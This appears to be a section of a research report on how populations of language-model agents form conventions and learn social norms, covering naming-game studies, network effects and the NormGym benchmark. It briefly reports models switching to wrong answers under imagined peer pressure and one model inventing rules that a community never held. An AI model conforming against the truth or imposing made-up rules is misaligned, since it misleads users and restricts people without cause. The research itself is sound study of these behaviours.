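According to the theory, people could recognise another group's norms in the same way they choose their own actions. Alice decides how to act by asking what a person like her would do. She can predict what a stranger from group A will do by asking what a person from A would do, using the same network and memories. She doesn't need a separate ability to read minds, though her prediction will be only as good as what she has read or seen of people from A.

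Suppose Alice has seen people scold berry-eaters in A, and now finds a berry bush in B. The berries remind her of the scolding, which the theory predicts will make her less likely to eat them. How much less likely depends on how strongly her network connects scoldings with places. The theory holds that norms depend on context, but it doesn't specify which parts of the context matter, so it can't predict whether she will treat the rule as ending at A's border.

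Ordinary speech may not help her either. Leibo and colleagues point out that people usually mention only the option they like best. Suppose half of a group prefers a strict rule, then a mild one, then none, and the other half has the reverse order. Everyone could accept the mild rule, but a learner who hears only first choices never learns that it is an option. Speech can also leave out how far a rule reaches. A listener who hears "we don't eat those" can't tell whether "we" means this family, this town or all decent people.

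Pattern completion may not be the simpler theory. A reward theorist has to choose a few numbers, whereas pattern completion relies on a network with billions of numbers learned from text. A network trained on different text might complete the same scene selfishly, generously or confusedly, and the theory would fit all three outcomes. It makes precise predictions only once someone has chosen a network, and those predictions come mostly from the network rather than the theory.

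It does, however, include two testable conjectures. Populations with established norms should tend to keep them, and newcomers should adopt them by observing sanctions. The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and must call to mind, from implicit ones, which practice has built into the network. When the two conflict, the implicit norm should usually determine behaviour. A language model in a new town would then tend to follow customs from its training rather than a rule it has just learned.

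### Agreeing on a name

Most studies of convention formation in language models use the naming game, a coordination game in which agents try to pick the same name. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with populations of 24 copies of one model. Two randomly chosen agents meet at a time, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five meetings and its score, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population.

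Populations of each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on a single letter. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters. Any agent could meet any other, so the experiment extends Shoham and Tennenholtz's earlier result to language-model agents but left little room for local conventions.

Surprisingly, some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable. With the whole alphabet available, populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start. With another set of ten letters, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference on their first move, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They also found it with only two letters, and suggest that it arises as agents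 build up different histories. An agent may have no preference when its memory is empty but, after a failed meeting, be slightly more likely to switch from Q to M than from M to Q. Over many meetings, that difference is enough to make the population favour M.

They also added agents that always used a new name, and found that committed minorities of these agents could impose it on everyone else. Earlier theoretical models had put the necessary share at between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people had found about 25%. A rough calculation shows why there should be a threshold. Suppose each uncommitted agent copies the name used by most of its last five partners. If 10% of the population is committed, only about 1% of the uncommitted agents will have met three or more committed agents in their last five meetings. At 25%, about 10% will have, and their switching leads others to switch.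 In a large population that follows this rule, the new name takes over once the committed share passes about 17%. Language models don't follow exactly this rule, and replacing a name that the population favours should take a larger minority than replacing one it doesn't.

### When every town runs on the same model

*Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) examines how collective bias changes with the number of agents. The researchers gave agents a choice of two words and found that interaction could amplify an individual preference, reverse it, or create a collective bias where individual agents had none. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) explains how the researchers simulated very large populations, for which running a language model at every meeting is too expensive. They showed each model every memory an agent could have, recorded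 its probability of choosing each word, and built simulated agents from those probabilities.

Anagnou and Salge (2026) explain what this means for norms in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Larger populations produced more predictable results. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

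Large populations have this effect because chance differences between agents average out. Suppose each agent has a 55% chance of starting with Q. In a group of 11, M is ahead after the first choices 37% of the time. In a group of 101 this falls to about 16%, and in a group of 1,001 to less than 0.1%. If groups then tend to follow their early majority, small ones can end up with either word, but large ones almost always choose Q.

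This makes agreement between groups harder to interpret. By the formula from the section on evidence, if a town would choose a rule with probability p without any contact, finding that rule in another town multiplies the odds of one shared rule by 1/p. With two equally likely words, the factor is 2. If both towns consist of ten thousand copies of one model, p may be close to 1 because the copies share their training, and the towns' agreement is then hardly evidence of a shared rule. A visitor who found Q in both towns, and then in ten more like them, could easily mistake Q for the only possible word.

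### When groups of models fragment

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, restricted which agents could meet. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks, in which each agent had three neighbours. In the four networks they call decentralised, every agent was only a few steps from every other, and an agent's neighbours were seldom neighbours of each other. The four centralised networks had tighter clusters or longer paths. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. They ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 meetings each.

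| Network | Meetings remembered | Matches in the last 50 meetings | Meetings until the run settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A run counted as settled when the number of letters in use had fallen to its final level, even if more than one letter remained. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more than decentralised ones. The combination that settled fastest, clusters with long memories, therefore also tended to stay divided. Agents in a cluster keep hearing the same letter from the same few neighbours, and a long memory makes them slow to respond to a different one. Forgetting helped Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulated agents agree for a similar reason.

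Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did, and the gap was larger with longer memories. These agents were best placed to discover that there was more than one convention. But their memory recorded only which letters they and their partners had chosen, not who the partner was. An agent between a Q cluster and an M cluster saw a mixture of Qs and Ms, and couldn't tell whether each neighbour used one letter consistently or everyone switched between the two. Hu and Leung's Q-learners had the same problem. An agent that also remembered who each partner was could use Q with one neighbour and M with the other.

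Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then asked what rule the models were following. A reward-based learner favors the choices that have earned it rewards so far. A belief-based learner tracks its partners' past choices and picks the letter they are most likely to choose next. This rule is called fictitious play. If an agent has chosen M twice and its partners chose Y both times, the reward-based learner has learned only that M failed, so it has no preference among the other nine letters, while the belief-based learner picks Y. Fictitious play fitted the models' choices better at every memory length.

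This is evidence of forecasting, though of a simple kind that requires only counting past choices. Instructions in the prompt also encouraged it. The agent was told to study its history and decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round, which is close to a description of fictitious play. A fairer test would describe the game without suggesting a method.

The researchers also showed 240 of these decisions to two models from other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This agreement suggests that replacing one company's model with another's wouldn't make two towns independent. It doesn't prove that the models share arbitrary preferences, because the prompt and the history often point to one letter.

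Outside these games, a convention can be harder to identify. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tracks words that AI agents used on their own online platform. Some agents founded a religious movement there, and the name for its followers, "crustafarian", spread to more than 521 agents in over 80 subcommunities. The study compares such words with language on eight Reddit forums and finds that a word can persist without its meaning becoming fixed. If so, counting the agents that use a word overstates how far they agree on its meaning.

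### Who decides what is at stake

In all of these games, agents match because researchers reward them for matching. Anagnou and Salge argue that such experiments show that language models can sustain norms when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form by themselves. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may have instructions to get a good deal and may also try to be helpful to the seller's agent, but nobody scores it on either. We can't infer from the payoffs of a laboratory game what rules a market full of such agents would develop.

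To look for norms without assuming a human psychology, they propose three tests. First, does behaviour in the group become more uniform? Second, does the pattern disappear if agents can no longer affect anything the others act as if they care about? Third, do separate runs under similar conditions end up with different patterns? The second test rules out cases such as animals all drinking at the only water hole. The third rules out races such as high-speed trading, where competition drives every market towards the fastest possible speed.

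They judge that the naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the third only weakly because of collective bias. In very large populations it fails the third, since every run ends with the same word. By this report's definitions, the shared letter is a convention rather than a norm, because agents lose out from a mismatch even if nobody punishes it. The third test is useful for norms too. If every isolated copy of a model would arrive at the same taboo, that taboo is not arbitrary in the way the berry taboo is.

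Models may also act as if approval mattered to them, which Anagnou and Salge call *emulated stakes*. They describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which a model that can answer a question correctly first reads that several other participants gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer, although the participants were only lines of text and couldn't react. In work by Bito and colleagues, models voted on questions with no correct answer, and five of the six conformed more under social pressure, for example when the ballot carried their name or the vote would count in a performance review. The models probably act this way because they learned from text by people who cared about approval, and from training that rewarded answers people liked.

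A language-model agent that joins a group might respond to disapproval even when no penalty comes with it. That could make it quick to learn local rules, or to copy a majority that isn't following any rule. Its statements are poor evidence of either, because a model can apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend measuring what agents do after a sanction.

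### Learning a rule nobody has written down

*NormGym* tests whether a model can learn rules that it couldn't have learned from its training data. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with six to ten agents in total, and must reach a target and then leave. Every agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. The community enforces one of 50 hidden norms.

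Twelve of the norms restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding everyone to use the left door. Eleven govern how or when agents move, for example by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, which may zigzag or bend to the left. The other eleven allocate shared resources, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete the move, but it loses 20 points and a red X appears on it for one step. Reaching both goals earns 20 points in total, so one violation cancels that reward.

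The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. At every step, the model chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm. It then carries its final guess into six new episodes, three in the café and three in a different building where the same norm applies. In each episode, taking the shortest route would break the norm. *Joint success* means that the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

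| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new building | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Reward learner, first design | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
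| Reward learner, second design | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |

Moving around the café was easy for the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule. The model mostly obeyed odd rules once they were stated, but this is limited evidence against the prediction that implicit norms override explicit ones, because few of these rules conflict with anything people feel strongly about. The four smaller open models in the study scored 3.3% or less in the café.

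The human figure in the table counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, which is all the researchers intended it to show, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

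The reward learners were deep Q-networks, which work like the Q-learner in earlier sections but use a neural network to estimate values. The researchers trained a separate network for each norm, for a million steps each. The networks reached almost no goals, even in the café where they had trained. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the first design reached every goal. The penalties had probably trained it to avoid moving before it could find a permitted route. This was a failure of exploration, so it is weak evidence about whether reward learners could tell two groups' norms apart.

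### What the models ignored

The models learned most from their own violations and almost nothing from seeing others comply. Most human participants reported relying on other people's behaviour, or equally on others' behaviour and their own mistakes. In one run, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that an agent must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none of them received a red X. The model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself at step 96.

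The community in this world punishes every violation, so one unpunished move was enough evidence to refute the belief. Even if we assume that the community punishes only one violation in ten, the probability of 173 violations in a row going unpunished is about one in 80 million.

The way the model received that evidence may be partly to blame. The prompt described the model's own sanctions in words but showed other agents' sanctions as marks in a picture. The prompt also kept only the last ten steps in full, so the model could have had about 31 of the 173 moves available at once, though that was still plenty. Researchers could test whether the model failed to see the sanctions or reasoned badly about them by listing everyone's sanctions in the text and checking whether the gap closes.

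The result is some evidence against Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers adopt norms by observing sanctions. These newcomers often failed to adopt the norm, and observing others was the channel they used least. However, the conjecture sets no time limit for adoption, and actors in the theory can search all their memories, which these models couldn't do.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a community that had one. Of all the rules it stated, 43% were inventions and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Following invented rules doesn't lower joint success unless it prevents the newcomer from finishing. These inventions would matter more if the newcomer could scold others, since it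 might enforce rules that nobody in the community held. NormGym tests obedience but not enforcement, because its agents can only move or wait.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better at telling norms from shared habits, which a pure imitator can't do. The researchers tested it on eight norms it had already mastered, but gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which were about forbidden doors, and in one of them it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way.

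Training a small model on 33 of the norms helped only a little. On the other 17, its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, when it practised both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves. Even then, it learned almost nothing from what others did. The study didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs coordinated well with strangers in Overcooked, so its scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

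### Whether the rule stops at the door

Each NormGym episode has one community with one fixed norm, so the scores don't measure whether a model can recognise that another community might have a different one. The test in a new building comes closest, but it rewards assuming that the norm carries over. A model that has learned to queue in a zigzag in the café is supposed to do the same at the post office. It would fail if it inferred that such an odd rule was probably peculiar to the café and walked straight up to the post office counter.

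Six of the norms do give each group its own rule. Under one of them, orange shirts must leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right. The newcomer wears each colour once in the café tests, so it has to know all three rules, and a model that succeeds has learned that different people have different duties. But these duties are parts of one arrangement that everyone in the café accepts, like separate entrances for staff and visitors. The published scores also combine these six norms with five others in a single family, on which Claude Opus 5 had its lowest score, 30.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.5%.

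Researchers could test the missing ability with their existing materials. After the 200 steps in the café, they could send the newcomer to a post office whose regulars follow another norm, or none, and then back to the café. Before the newcomer entered each building, they could ask it what would happen to a customer who broke the café's rule there.

A model that applied the café's rule everywhere would queue in a zigzag in both places and predict red Xs in both. One that started afresh each time would have to relearn the café's rule when it returned. A model that treated the rule as local would be uncertain about the post office on its first visit, watch the other customers before joining the queue, and go back to the zigzag in the café without another penalty. Adding a customer who mistakenly thinks he is still in the café would test whether the model can also account for someone else's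 false belief.
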